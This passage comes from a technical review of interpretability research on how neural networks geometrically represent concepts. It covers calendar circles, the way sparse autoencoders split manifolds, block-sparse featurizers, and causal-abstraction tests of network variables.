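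The two theories also disagree at very short distances. If similarity falls off exponentially, the cosine drops in proportion to d instead of d², so the distance between vectors grows as √d. The measured length of a path would then keep growing as it was divided into smaller steps, and Modell and colleagues' theorem would not apply. Keeping only the slow waves removes the problem. This may be one reason why Modell and colleagues generally had to reduce the vectors to a few dimensions before the distances made sense.

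They explain the ripples by arguing that bending through extra dimensions lets later layers compute more functions of a value, such as its square, with a weighted sum. That could be an advantage, but it can't explain the ripples in word2vec.

### When interference helps

Neither theory involves a network that has to recover many features from too few dimensions. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, return to this problem with the autoencoder from *Toy Models of Superposition*, but replace its made-up features with words. They cut Wikipedia articles into blocks of 20 lines or paragraphs and record which of 10,000 common words each block contains, using a one or a zero for each word. The true features are known because they are the words.

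The network reconstructs word i as

x′ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ)

where the sum, over all other words j, is the interference. In the original toy model this was noise for the ReLU to remove. In real text, "December" is evidence for "Christmas", so interference between them can bring the reconstruction closer to the truth. Given "Christmas" alone, the network reconstructs it at about 0.2 instead of 1. In 81 per cent of the test blocks that contain the word, the surrounding words improve on this. When December appears without Christmas, the offset and the ReLU help to prevent a false reading.

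Sharing directions also allows smaller weights. If four seasons each have a separate unit vector, the squared lengths of the vectors add up to 4, while arranging the seasons on a two-dimensional circle requires a total of only 2. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favours the circle.

Prieto and colleagues found that such arrangements depend on how many dimensions the network has. When they trained it on twelve artificial months with cyclic correlations, it arranged the months in a ring if it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten, it used pairs of opposite directions. With twelve, it gave each month its own orthogonal direction. On real text, words with related meanings formed clear clusters at 200 dimensions and weaker ones at 800, but weight decay restored the clusters at 800. As the network grew, the months lost their circular arrangement before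 the rarer Roman numerals did.

A small transformer also produced clusters and a ring of months, but its task, reporting which words had appeared so far, was much closer to the autoencoder's than to predicting the next word.

The input in these experiments contained twelve separate yes-or-no features, one per month. A linear readout could recover them from the 1,000-dimensional network with an R² of 0.98, yet their vectors formed a ring. A ring of vectors, such as a calendar circle, is therefore not enough to show that a network has a single two-dimensional feature. Prieto and colleagues conclude that such rings need not contradict either version of the linear representation hypothesis.

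### Presence and value

Correlations can't explain the circles in networks trained on modular addition, because every pair of numbers appears exactly once, so no two numbers occur together more often than others. Prieto and colleagues call the features in these networks value-coding, meaning that each feature is a number, such as a coordinate or the cosine of an angle, that a linear probe can read. A presence-coding feature is instead a yes-or-no property, such as whether the word is "cat", that a linear classifier can detect.

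In a second example, the researchers trained a network to say in which of eight compass directions one US city lies from another. The data gave no city a special association with any other. A linear probe still recovered the coordinates of cities it had not been trained on, with an R² of 0.98. The researchers then kept only the directions that carried these coordinates, or removed only those directions, and measured accuracy in per cent.

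| Network | Unchanged | Only the values kept | Values removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| City directions | 97.9 | 93.2 | 22.4 |
| Modular addition | 100 | 94.0 | 3.1 |

Prieto and colleagues suggest telling the two kinds apart by checking whether a shape matches the way features occur together in the data. If it doesn't, the task is the more likely cause, but the network may still compute with a shape that does match. A linear probe can read a cosine and a sine from any ring in a plane, so the ring of months also fits the definition of value-coding. Removing the ring and observing the output, as in the table, is a better test of whether the network uses it.

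Like latitude, other value-coding features fit awkwardly with Olah's scaling condition.

### Describing the arrangement without labels

A dictionary of features lists vectors without showing which ones belong together. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, propose to find these groups with the frame operator

F = WWᵀ

where each column of W is a feature's vector. The more familiar table of dot products, WᵀW, compares features pair by pair, so its rows and columns move when someone reorders the features. F stays the same.

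In their example, rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, and heads and tails point in opposite directions along a perpendicular axis. F has the eigenvalue 1.5 throughout the plane, where three unit vectors share two dimensions, and 2 along the axis, where two unit vectors share one dimension. The reciprocals of these eigenvalues give each gesture two-thirds of a dimension and each side of the coin half a dimension. For features that spread across several eigenspaces (sets of directions with the same eigenvalue), the researchers calculate what share of the feature's squared length lies in each. They prove that in the toy model, once features use all the available capacity, each one lies entirely within a single eigenspace.

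This is a useful way to find groups, but it can't explain the order within them, because F doesn't depend on which day has which vector. If Tuesday and Friday swapped vectors, for example, F would stay the same. This limitation doesn't show in the example because the three corners of an equilateral triangle are equally far apart, so swapping any two leaves their similarities unchanged.

Ivanov and colleagues also distinguish incidental interference, where unrelated features share space to save room, from structural interference, where features share space because they are related. The frame operator can't make this distinction either. For five features in a regular pentagon, it has the value 2.5 in every direction of the plane, whether the features are unrelated or are stages of a cycle. Distinguishing the two cases requires the labels and the data.

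### Geometry that nonsense also has

Some geometry comes from the method of analysis. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe, Jiang and Veitch, 2025) reported that categories such as mammals and birds form the corners of a simplex, the many-dimensional version of a triangle, and that the vector for "animal" is perpendicular to the step from "animal" to "mammal". Golechha and colleagues found similar patterns using categories that each contained about a hundred unrelated objects. They found the same patterns when they replaced the model's output vectors with random, untrained ones.

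The analysis begins by whitening the output vectors, which means rescaling the space so that they vary equally in all directions. This pushes them towards being orthogonal, and random vectors in many dimensions are nearly orthogonal anyway. In the 2,048 dimensions of the Gemma model in question, the cosine between two random vectors is typically about 1/√2048, or 0.02. Now take three orthogonal unit vectors a, b and c, and let their average, m = (a + b + c)/3, represent a category. Then

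m · (a − m) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

A category's vector is perpendicular to the vector from the category to a member. This holds whether the category consists of three related words, such as "poodle", "beagle" and "collie", or three unrelated ones, such as "poodle", "sandwich" and "Tuesday".

Park's team replied in the comments on an earlier version of the critique, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*. They agreed that their experiments had lacked baselines and added several. Orthogonality still appeared when they shuffled which word had which vector, because they had estimated each category's vector partly from the same words as its subcategory's vector. When they used separate words for the two estimates, the orthogonality disappeared for the shuffled vectors but not for the real ones. Some of the result about hierarchies therefore seems to hold, though the simplices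 remain weak evidence.

Random baselines matter most for findings that high dimensions or the method would produce anyway, such as near-orthogonality, simplices, clusters on a low-dimensional map, and groups that separate after a projection chosen to separate them. Comparison with an untrained network can show whether a shape depends on training, and comparison with nonsense categories can show whether it depends on meaning. For claims about arrangement, researchers can shuffle the labels, as Li and colleagues did for their groups of atoms. Shuffled labels would rarely reproduce calendar order, since there are 360 ways to order seven days around a ring and nearly 20 million ways to order twelve months, ignoring starting point and direction.

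### How much of the critique this answers

The statistical account explains Mendel's main example well. It also avoids the earlier objections to a table of correlations, because Karkada and colleagues take their correlations from text, not from the model's vectors, and replace the table for the months with a short formula that predicts both the order and the ripples. So far the account works for times and places, whose coordinates researchers know in advance. They have no such coordinates for a concept like refusal, and Karkada and colleagues say their theory does not yet cover hierarchies.

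It is less clear whether this supports superposition. In the theorem about word embeddings, the circle forms because training makes dot products match the associations between words. It does not come from a lack of space, since the theorem assumes enough dimensions for every pattern. Prieto and colleagues' autoencoder is trained only to recover the words, and its circle disappears when there is room to store them separately. As language models get wider, their calendar circles should persist if the models resemble the embeddings but fade if they resemble the autoencoder, unless weight decay preserves them. Only the autoencoder's circle is a product of superposition, and even there the interference is useful, which the strict version of the theory does not allow.

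Text statistics can explain why GPT-2 and Llama both arrange the weekdays in order around a circle, but not what either model does with that circle. Wurgaft and colleagues found that Llama's activations and its output probabilities for weekdays form closely matching curves, but both curves could get their shape from the same text. Karkada and colleagues themselves treat where geometry comes from and how models use it as separate research programmes.

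The theory is also about words, but networks represent some quantities that are not words. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, represents the number of characters so far on a line as a curve. The text does not state this number, so the model has to calculate it before representing it, and could not have learned the curve simply from which words appear near each other.

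## What dictionaries of directions and of subspaces recover from manifolds (2026)

Gurnee and colleagues' dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku split the character-count curve among ten atoms, and nothing in it indicated that they belonged together. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examine whether sparse autoencoders usually split curved concepts this way. Most of these researchers work at Goodfire, an interpretability company that has also proposed a replacement for the sparse autoencoder.

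### A sum of curved pieces

The paper starts from a model called the additive mixture of manifolds:

x = Σ fᵢ(mᵢ), summed over the few manifolds i that are active

Here mᵢ is a point on manifold i, and fᵢ maps that manifold into activation space. For a sentence about a hot Tuesday, the sum might include a point from a ring of weekdays and one from a curve of temperatures. If every manifold is a ray from the origin, each term is a fixed direction multiplied by a strength, and the model reduces to the 2022 hypothesis. The model is looser than Olah's version because it doesn't require a vector's length to represent intensity.

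Bhalla and colleagues present this as a working assumption and do not claim that networks satisfy it. They call the word "manifold" partly a convention and "partly hope", and say it is an open problem whether real activations meet the strict mathematical definition.

To show that such structures are common, they chose nine concepts and recorded Llama 3.1 8B's activations at layer 19. Most of the prompts came from templates that vary one quantity, such as "Today it's 40 degrees Fahrenheit outside". In plots of the principal components, weekdays formed a circle, years a helix, and colours a bowl-shaped surface with hue running around it. But the paper lists temperature, age, formality and sentence length as lines. Some of these lines may be bent, but a single direction can represent a quantity that keeps rising along a bent line, so these four concepts are weak evidence against directions.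 Since little else varied in the templates, the chosen quantity was also likely to dominate the plots.

Bhalla and colleagues also steered the model by moving its activations in short straight steps from one group's average to the next. As they steered toward higher temperatures, the probabilities of words such as "freezing", "chilly", "warm" and "hot" changed smoothly. This experiment is close to the control missing from Wurgaft and colleagues' experiments. The result suggests that steering can be smooth without a fitted curve between the averages, although Bhalla and colleagues did not compare the two methods.

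### When a few atoms are enough

Suppose a manifold lies in a flat region of k dimensions. In the best case, an autoencoder would reserve k atoms for it and use the same k atoms for every point. Bhalla and colleagues call this subspace capture. A dictionary captures a manifold with precision ε if there is a fixed set S of at most k atoms for which

‖x − Σ zᵢ(x)Dᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every point x on the manifold

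The sum is over the atoms in S. Dᵢ is the vector for atom i, and zᵢ(x) is its coefficient for the point x.

A theorem gives conditions under which this happens. Some set of k atoms must span exactly the manifold's flat region, and the autoencoder must reconstruct the manifold with an error of at most λ. The atoms must also be sufficiently different from one another. If μ is the largest absolute cosine between any two atoms in the dictionary, the condition is

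μ < 1/(2k − 1)

The bound is 1/3 for a circle, where k = 2, and 1/11 for a curve that bends through six dimensions, like the character count. If all the conditions hold, an idealised decoder captures the manifold with an error proportional to λ.

The idealised decoder is orthogonal matching pursuit, which picks atoms one at a time to explain as much as possible of what remains. Unlike the trained encoder of a standard sparse autoencoder, it can give atoms negative coefficients. With only positive coefficients, two atoms in a plane can reach only the points between them, so covering a whole ring around the origin takes at least three. But among any three directions in a plane, at least one pair has an absolute cosine of 0.5 or more, which is above the bound of 1/3. So any dictionary that can cover such a ring with positive coefficients violates the theorem's condition, unless a constant offset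 moves the ring to one side of the origin. The theorem shows that a dictionary of directions can contain the right subspace, but it gives little indication of whether ordinary training will find and use it.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

Capture is one of three ways a dictionary can represent a manifold. For a ring of weekdays, it would mean that the same few atoms are active for every weekday and only their coefficients change, like coordinates on a map.

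In shattering, each atom covers a different part of the manifold, with little overlap. A manifold for the days of the week would have one atom for Monday, another for Tuesday, and so on. The number of atoms depends on the manifold's size and how finely the dictionary divides it, not on how many dimensions the manifold spans.

Dilution lies between capture and shattering. Several atoms are active at each point, and the set changes gradually along the manifold. For example, one atom might cover Monday to Wednesday, another the weekend, and a third only Saturday. In total, dilution uses many more atoms than capture would need. Bhalla and colleagues use "tiling" for both shattering and dilution. They borrow the idea from neuroscience, where cells in the hippocampus each respond to one region of a room and together encode an animal's position.

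The usual training penalty, which is on the sum of the coefficients, favours tiling. On a ring of radius 1, with four atoms that point along the two axes in both directions, two atoms can reconstruct any point exactly, and their coefficients add up to 1.27 on average. With twelve evenly spaced atoms, two neighbours can do the same with coefficients that add up to only about 1.02 on average. Adding eight atoms therefore reduces the penalty by about a fifth. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, had already modelled how such shapes affect the rate at which reconstruction improves as dictionaries grow.

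### Shapes with known answers

To see which regime occurs, Bhalla and colleagues first built data from known manifolds. They made six versions of each of eight kinds of shape, including circles, spheres, doughnuts, Möbius strips and line segments. They placed these 48 manifolds at random in 128 dimensions. Each data point was the sum of four points, one from each of four randomly chosen manifolds, plus a little noise. They then trained autoencoders with 512 atoms, allowing between 3 and 25 active atoms per input.

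For each manifold, they selected the few atoms whose directions best explained it, rebuilt its contribution from those atoms alone, and measured the R² of the reconstruction. They report that capture was best with about four active atoms and got worse with fewer or more. With many active atoms, the dictionaries showed dilution.

The peak at four active atoms is puzzling. The eight shapes span 2.6 dimensions on average, so capturing four shapes at once should take ten or eleven active atoms. With only four atoms, each manifold gets about one, and one atom cannot span a plane. The paper's analysis of which atoms depend on one another separates the manifolds most cleanly at about 8 to 16 active atoms, which is closer to the ten or eleven expected. The benchmark is good evidence that the number of active atoms affects how a dictionary divides a manifold, but it doesn't show which number is best.

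### Dictionaries for Llama

The researchers then trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on Llama's layer 19, with dictionaries of 32,768 or 65,536 atoms, and repeated the measurement for the concepts they had plotted. The R² kept rising well after the number of selected atoms passed the number of dimensions, as each added atom covered another part of the manifold. It would have levelled off at that number if the dictionaries had captured the manifolds. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that current autoencoders dilute manifolds, meaning that the reconstruction preserves the geometry but no small group of atoms contains it.

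That conclusion seems to describe the dictionaries correctly, but whether dilution is a fault depends on the concept. The weekday plots show atoms that each respond mainly to one day. If Llama represents the week as seven separate states, as Gupta and colleagues' experiments suggest, then one atom per day is a good description and there is no continuous ring to break up.

For years, most of the autoencoders learned some atoms for the last digit, each active once every ten years, and others for the decade. Bhalla and colleagues compare these atoms to neurons that tile a space, but an atom active in 1907, 1917 and 1927 looks more like a sensible feature in its own right, because those years aren't a continuous stretch of the timeline. An atom for years ending in 7 would mark one point on the period-ten circle that Kantamneni and Tegmark found for numbers. The dictionary may have divided the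 circle of last digits, but its separation of digits from decades could reflect how the model represents years.

### Grouping atoms by when they are active

If a manifold's atoms are scattered through a dictionary, researchers need a way to collect them. Engels and colleagues clustered atoms with similar vectors. Bhalla and colleagues object that atoms on opposite sides of a manifold may point in quite different directions, and that under capture the atoms may be nearly orthogonal. They instead group atoms by when the atoms are active, using the Ising model, originally a model of magnets.

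Let sᵢ be 1 if atom i is active on an input and −1 if it isn't. The model gives each pattern of activity the probability

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

The first sum is over pairs of atoms. The number hᵢ accounts for how often atom i is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures the relation between atoms i and j once the others are taken into account. For example, if the activity of two atoms is correlated only because both depend on a third, their coupling should be close to zero.

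Capture should produce positive couplings, because the same atoms are active together at every point. Shattering should produce negative ones, because an atom for Monday and an atom for Tuesday exclude each other, and dilution should produce a mixture. The method therefore groups atoms with strong couplings of either sign and keeps the groups whose activity varies mainly in a few dimensions.

On the artificial data, the groups matched the true manifolds. To test the method on Llama, the researchers took three atoms each for colours, days and temperatures and compared five measures of similarity. Ising couplings separated the three concepts clearly, while the similarity of the atoms' vectors did not. A much simpler measure, the probability that one atom is active given that another is, also separated them clearly. This test is not enough to reject vector similarity, because it used only nine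 atoms and Engels and colleagues had found their calendar circles using that method.

Another drawback of strong negative couplings is that atoms can be mutually exclusive without belonging to the same manifold. For example, atoms for the words "Wednesday" and "the" will hardly ever be active on the same token. When a dictionary shatters the week into a separate atom for each day, neither the couplings nor counts of how often atoms are active together determine the order of the days. Researchers see the order only when they plot the space that the atoms' vectors span.

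Applied to a whole dictionary, the method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group that nobody had been looking for, which seems to track the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. The method is therefore a useful source of hypotheses, but Bhalla and colleagues call it a workaround because atoms with mixed roles blur the couplings.

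### What tiling might explain

Bhalla and colleagues argue that tiling accounts for several well-known shortcomings of sparse autoencoders, including that dictionaries differ between training runs. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features, and *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) states in its subtitle that functional behaviour does not guarantee feature reproducibility. Tiling is a natural explanation, since the tiles could lie anywhere around a ring.

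Matching atoms across different kinds of autoencoder gives some evidence for this. The atoms' vectors corresponded only weakly, and their activity on random text only slightly better, but their activity on points from a single manifold corresponded strongly. Some of that agreement is automatic, because any two dictionaries that reconstruct the seven days well must respond differently to different days. The comparison also did not cover repeated runs of one kind of autoencoder. And tiles can be stable, as they were for the character count.

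Steering with a single atom also often works badly. For curved concepts, a plausible explanation is that adding two points on the curve can give a point off it. On an idealised ring, for example, adding Thursday's vector to Monday's produces neither day. Bhalla and colleagues' steering experiments don't test this explanation, because they move between averages and never push along single atoms. It also can't explain brittle steering for a concept that lies along one direction.

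The last complaint is that automatic labels can hide the connection between atoms on the same manifold. In Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a less technical account of the work, an atom at one end of the temperature manifold is labeled "Cold weather and its effects", and an atom at the other end is labeled "Extreme heat and its effects on activities and environments". Both labels may be accurate, but neither mentions temperature as a scale, and someone reading a list of 32,768 labels would have no reason to connect them. Bhalla and colleagues go further and say that labels for isolated atoms will be meaningless or spurious. The temperature example doesn't support that, since its labels are correct but incomplete.

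### Blocks instead of atoms

If the difficulty is that one atom is too small a unit, an obvious remedy is to use a larger one. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, replace the atoms with blocks, each of which is a small subspace spanned by b directions. They call the result a block-sparse featurizer. An activation vector is now a sum of contributions from a few blocks:

x ≈ Σ z_g D_g

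D_g holds the directions of block g, and z_g is a list of b coordinates. This is the sum of subspaces that Engels and colleagues proposed in 2024, turned into a training method. The objective is to minimise

½‖x − Σ z_g D_g‖² + λ × (number of active blocks)

The penalty for an active block is the same however many of its coordinates are in use, so the method uses few blocks but can represent any point inside an active one. Fel and colleagues derive this objective by assuming that the data come from blocks that are usually off and that, when a block is on, every point within a certain distance of the origin is equally likely.

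Finding the exact minimum takes too long in practice, so they tried three approximations. One keeps the k blocks whose coordinate lists have the greatest length and sets the others to zero. Another does the same but requires the directions within a block to be orthogonal, and uses the same directions for encoding and decoding. The third shrinks every block by a fixed amount:

z_g → max(1 − θ/‖z_g‖, 0) z_g

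With θ = 1, a block at (3, 4) moves to (2.4, 3.2). Its length shrinks from 5 to 4 but its angle stays the same, so it still represents the same point on a ring. A block shorter than 1 becomes zero. All three methods allow negative coordinates, because positive ones alone would confine a two-dimensional block to a quarter of its plane. Michael Byun of Goodfire said in TechTalks' *Why Goodfire’s block-sparse featurizers are a breakthrough in AI interpretability* that dropping the requirement that values be positive was one of the main fixes.

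An active block's length measures how strongly the concept is present, and its coordinates show which variety of the concept is present. The block itself is flat, so if the activations form a ring inside it, researchers have to discover this afterwards by plotting them.

Fel and colleagues measured how well a single block recovered each manifold's contribution to artificial sums of manifolds. They included two other recent methods that use multidimensional units, Francel's SMixAE and Shafran and colleagues' MFA. SMixAE originally allowed only positive values. MFA assumes that each activation vector belongs to one region, so it has trouble when several concepts are present at once.

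| Method | R² as published | R² after changes by Fel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Block-sparse featurizers | 0.93 to 0.97 | – |
| SMixAE | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.53 | – |
| MFA | 0.38 | 0.88 |

The best possible score was 0.99. The result is strong, but the data follow the method's own assumption, so it can't show that real activations are sums of manifolds. The improvement in the other two methods suggests that the principle matters more than the details.

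### Curves, light and pretzels

The most convincing real example comes from InceptionV1, an older image classifier. In 2020 Cammarata and colleagues described neurons in its early layers that each respond to curves of a particular orientation. In 2024 Gorton found more curve detectors among the atoms of a sparse autoencoder, and these filled most of the gaps between the neurons' orientations. Fel and colleagues trained a featurizer with 16-dimensional blocks, and a single block covered all 360 degrees of orientation.

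As a curve in the image turned, the block's coordinates traced a closed loop made up of several waves. Waves with one, two and three cycles per full turn accounted for 59, 18 and 12 per cent of the variance. The two-cycle wave is the same for a curve and its upside-down copy, which explains an old observation that some curve neurons respond equally to both. Orientation is continuous and the researchers controlled it exactly, so the atoms here look like fragments of one feature.

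They next studied DINOv3, a general-purpose image model. They rendered twelve objects under a simulated sun and searched for blocks that changed with the lighting in the same way for every object. One block followed the amount of sunlight reaching the object, and another followed the amount of shadow. However, the measure that followed the true brightness was the block's length, which is a single number, so a concept like this might fit along one direction just as well.

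The paper's evidence up to this point is statistical, as its authors say. To test whether blocks affect a model's output, they used Stable Diffusion XL, which generates images from text. They asked it for a pretzel and set one block to different values from real activations, which changed the pretzel's twists and braids. Grids of hats and coffee cups also varied gradually from one square to the next, although the axes of the grids had no clear meaning. The evidence from these tests is mainly pictures, and the paper doesn't measure how steering with a block compares to steering with several atoms at once.

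### Are most concepts multidimensional?

In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun generalize from DINOv3 to conclude that most concepts in vision models seem to have two to four dimensions. Engels and colleagues, by contrast, searched two language models in 2024 and found clear circles only for calendar concepts.

One argument for the new claim is that blocks give a shorter description of the activations. Fel and colleagues count the bits needed to transmit an activation vector, including the bits that identify the active blocks. Reconstruction error can't settle the comparison, because larger blocks always reconstruct better. Suppose there are twelve directions in four blocks of three. Identifying two active blocks means choosing one of 6 pairs, which takes about 2.6 bits. Identifying any six active directions means choosing one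 of 924 sets, which takes about 9.9 bits. However, each block needs more coordinates than a single direction does.

On DINOv3, blocks with more than one dimension gave shorter descriptions than single directions at every dictionary size tested, which favours blocks. The best block size was between two and four dimensions, but it fell as the number of blocks grew, so it depends partly on the dictionary and not only on the model.

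The other argument uses stable rank, which is the total variance of a block's coordinates divided by the variance along its widest direction. A ring in a plane has a stable rank of 2. Even when blocks had 16 dimensions available, their average stable rank levelled off at about 3. A typical block could still use more than three dimensions. For example, a block with a variance of 1 in one direction and 0.2 in each of the other fifteen uses all sixteen, but its stable rank is 4.

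A larger problem is that stable rank doesn't distinguish one two-dimensional feature from two one-dimensional features that share a block. The objective encourages such sharing because it doesn't penalize using more dimensions of a block that is already active. Training can therefore use one block instead of two for directions that often occur in the same images, such as one for wheels and one for roads. Engels and colleagues' test of irreducibility would count such a block as two features if its coordinates vary independently.

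The 2024 and 2026 studies therefore addressed different questions. Engels and colleagues used a method built on single directions to look for irreducible shapes. Fel and colleagues measured how many dimensions blocks use when the method allows them several. Images also probably contain more continuous variation than text. Fel and colleagues could make the results easier to compare by applying the irreducibility indices to their 32,000 blocks. They could also train a featurizer on artificial data made only of single directions that tend to occur together. If the blocks still had an average stable rank of 3, the figure for DINOv3 would be weak evidence about its concepts.

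Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks would suit language and video poorly. TechTalks says this is because language is discrete, so single directions work well there. That can't be the whole explanation, since language models also represent numbers and character counts on curves. The suspicion about language is also in tension with the claim by Bhalla and colleagues, many of them the same researchers, that manifolds are ubiquitous in language models. Both views could hold if the curves in language models are arranged in hierarchies or change over the course of a text, which a fixed set of blocks would miss.

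### Evidence from outside Goodfire

The two main papers share many authors, and Goodfire has a commercial interest in tools that find manifolds. The best outside support for the diagnosis is still Anthropic's work on line breaks, which found the same kind of fragmentation in a model that Goodfire did not study. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (Liao, Yang and Wei, 2026) also reports fragmentation in models that handle both images and text, where the concepts learned by ordinary autoencoders often cover disjoint regions on the visual side. The paper studies whether a concept matches across images and text, so it supports the claim of fragmentation more than the explanation in terms of curves.

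The remedy has less outside support. In an online discussion of *Structuring Sparsity*, one commenter thought its method was the first that seemed to work on toy models of manifold discovery, and was surprised at how little attention it had received. Another agreed that single directions leave out too much but called the method "lossy" because it still infers concepts from how well a dictionary fits the activations. This commenter wanted to read the exact manifold from the network's weights.

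That criticism resembles Bushnaq's objection that a dictionary of activations may contain a feature for giraffes when the network computes with size and furriness. A block for giraffes, with coordinates for fatness and neck length, would have the same fault as an atom for fat giraffes if no later layer uses the block as a unit. The closing discussion of *Structuring Sparsity*, which Bushnaq co-authored, calls a featurizer a hypothesis about how the activations arise. Testing that hypothesis against the network would require finding weights that use a block's coordinates together, as Gurnee and colleagues did for the character count.

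## Variables and their geometry as the basic units (2022 to 2026)

A block groups coordinates that seem to belong together, but training a featurizer doesn't reveal what the network does with them. Another proposal includes that use in its basic unit, the computational variable, which consists of a set of possible values, a way of encoding them in the activations, and operations that read, change or write them. On this view, "Tuesday" is a value, "day of the week" is the variable, and the circle is how a model encodes the variable's values.

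### Program memory and activations

The comparison with computer programs predates most of the work on circles. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Olah likened a trained network to a program available only as machine code. The parameters correspond to the instructions, the architecture to the processor and the activations to the memory. A line such as y = x + 5 means little until the reader knows what x and y stand for, which depends on how the rest of the program uses them. Someone working from machine code has no variable names, and must also decide where in memory one variable ends and the next begins. Olah thought that understanding a network requires dividing its memory into variables in this way, because the number of possible memory states grows exponentially with the size of the memory, while a description of what happens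 to each variable can be short.

His table of correspondences pairs a variable with a neuron or a feature direction. Each variable in this version holds one number, so "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" would be two variables. The later proposal keeps the comparison but lets a variable occupy a plane, a curve or something else.

Goodfire's May 2026 essay *The World Inside Neural Networks*, by Atticus Geiger and others, states the later view most boldly: "geometric structures are the data structures of neural networks". A stack, for example, is a data structure that a program changes by adding or removing the top item. The essay argues that nobody could fully explain how a laptop sorts numbers without knowing what bits are, and that fully explaining a network's computations likewise requires understanding its geometry.

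The essay doesn't provide everything its analogy requires. Programmers define a stack by its operations, and the same stack can be stored in memory in several ways. By that standard, a circle is closer to a memory layout, at least until someone finds an operation that depends on its shape. The character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku meets the standard, because the weights of an attention head align it with the curve for line width. The weekday circle in Llama doesn't meet it yet, since Llama seems to convert days to numbers before adding them. The essay's main demonstration steers along the curve of car positions in Mountain Car, but it doesn't identify such an operation either.

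### Matching a program to a network

Causal abstraction is a formal test of whether a network implements a given program. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) treats the network and the program as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with its possible values and a mechanism that computes its value from those of other variables. For example, a program that finds the weekday a given number of days after another might have variables for the starting day S, the number of days D and the answer A. If the weekdays are numbered from 0 to 6, then A = S + D, wrapping around to 0 after 6. In the network's causal model, each neuron is a variable.

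To match a program to a network, a researcher assigns each program variable its own group of neurons and a rule that turns the group's activations into a value. Geiger and colleagues give an example in which two neurons compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁) from inputs that are 0 or 1. Both neurons are 0 if x₁ and x₂ match, and otherwise one of them is 1. The variable "the first two inputs match" is therefore true when the two activations are equal, and neither neuron encodes it alone.

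The match is exact if

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)) for every allowed intervention i

Lᵢ is the network after the intervention, and H_ω(i) is the program after the corresponding intervention. Run gives the values of all variables after the model has run, and τ translates activations into program values. Intervening on the network and then translating its activations must give the same result as translating the intervention and then running the program. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that this agreement alone doesn't show where the network represents each variable, which is why the assignment of groups matters.

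*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as a node in such a causal graph. A feature has an input side, which determines its value for each input, and an output side, which determines how that value affects the output. Probing tests only the input side, and steering only the output side.

### Two days after Monday

The usual experiment is an interchange intervention. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies one part of the activations from the second run into the first, and lets the first run continue. Suppose the first prompt asks what day is two days after Monday (Wednesday), and the second asks what day is four days after Friday (Tuesday). The program predicts a different answer depending on which variable the copied part encodes.

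| What the copied part encodes | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| The starting day | Sunday, two days after Friday |
| The number of days | Friday, four days after Monday |
| Both, or the answer itself | Tuesday |
| None of these | Wednesday |

Researchers repeat this over many pairs of prompts and report the share of outputs that match the program, called the interchange intervention accuracy.

Feucht and colleagues' transfers in Llama were tests of this kind. The result they copied from a question about months acted as a whole number, not as a month, which shows that an experiment can also reveal a variable's set of values.

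The test provides much less evidence about the shape of a variable's encoding than about whether the network uses the variable. An interchange intervention uses only activations from real prompts, so it never tests the points between two days. It can't distinguish a program that rotates an angle from one that looks up seven separate states, because both predict the same answers. The test would also succeed in a network whose encoding swapped the positions of Tuesday and Friday, if its later layers had learned that order.

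### Learning where a variable is stored

Most variables don't have their own neurons. In a made-up network with two neurons, the sum of their activations is a count, and the first minus the second is 1 while the network is counting up and −1 while it is counting down. The activation vector (3, 2) then means a count of 5 on the way up, and (4, 5) means a count of 9 on the way down. Copying the first neuron's activation from the second vector into the first vector gives (4, 2), which changes the count to 6 and the difference to 2, a value that never occurs. Copying the sum instead and keeping the difference gives (5, 4), which means a count of 9 on the way up.

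Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and other researchers developed, learns which combinations to copy. It starts with a rotation Q of the activation space and reserves a few of the rotated coordinates for the variable. For each pair of prompts, it replaces the activation vector h with

h′ = Q⁻¹[(1 − D)Qh + DQh_source]

where h_source comes from the other prompt and D selects the reserved coordinates. The network runs on from h′, and the method compares its output with the program's prediction. Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation to bring the two closer, while the network's weights stay fixed. The researcher has to supply the program and choose the number of coordinates. The accuracy that counts is on pairs the search didn't train on.

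### Networks that learned to count

Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, applied the method to networks trained without number labels. Each sequence contained 1 to 20 items followed by a trigger, after which the network had to produce one response token per item and then stop. The researchers left sequences of 4, 9, 14 and 17 items out of training, and analysed only networks that solved more than 99 per cent of the problems.

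They compared two programs. One keeps a single count, which goes up with each item and down with each response, and a phase variable that records whether the responses have begun. The other counts items and responses separately and stops when the counts are equal. In recurrent networks trained on three kinds of item, swaps based on the single count matched their program better than swaps based on separate counts. A plot of the activations was consistent with this result. The activations moved in steps along a line as items arrived, jumped sideways at the trigger, and returned along a parallel line.

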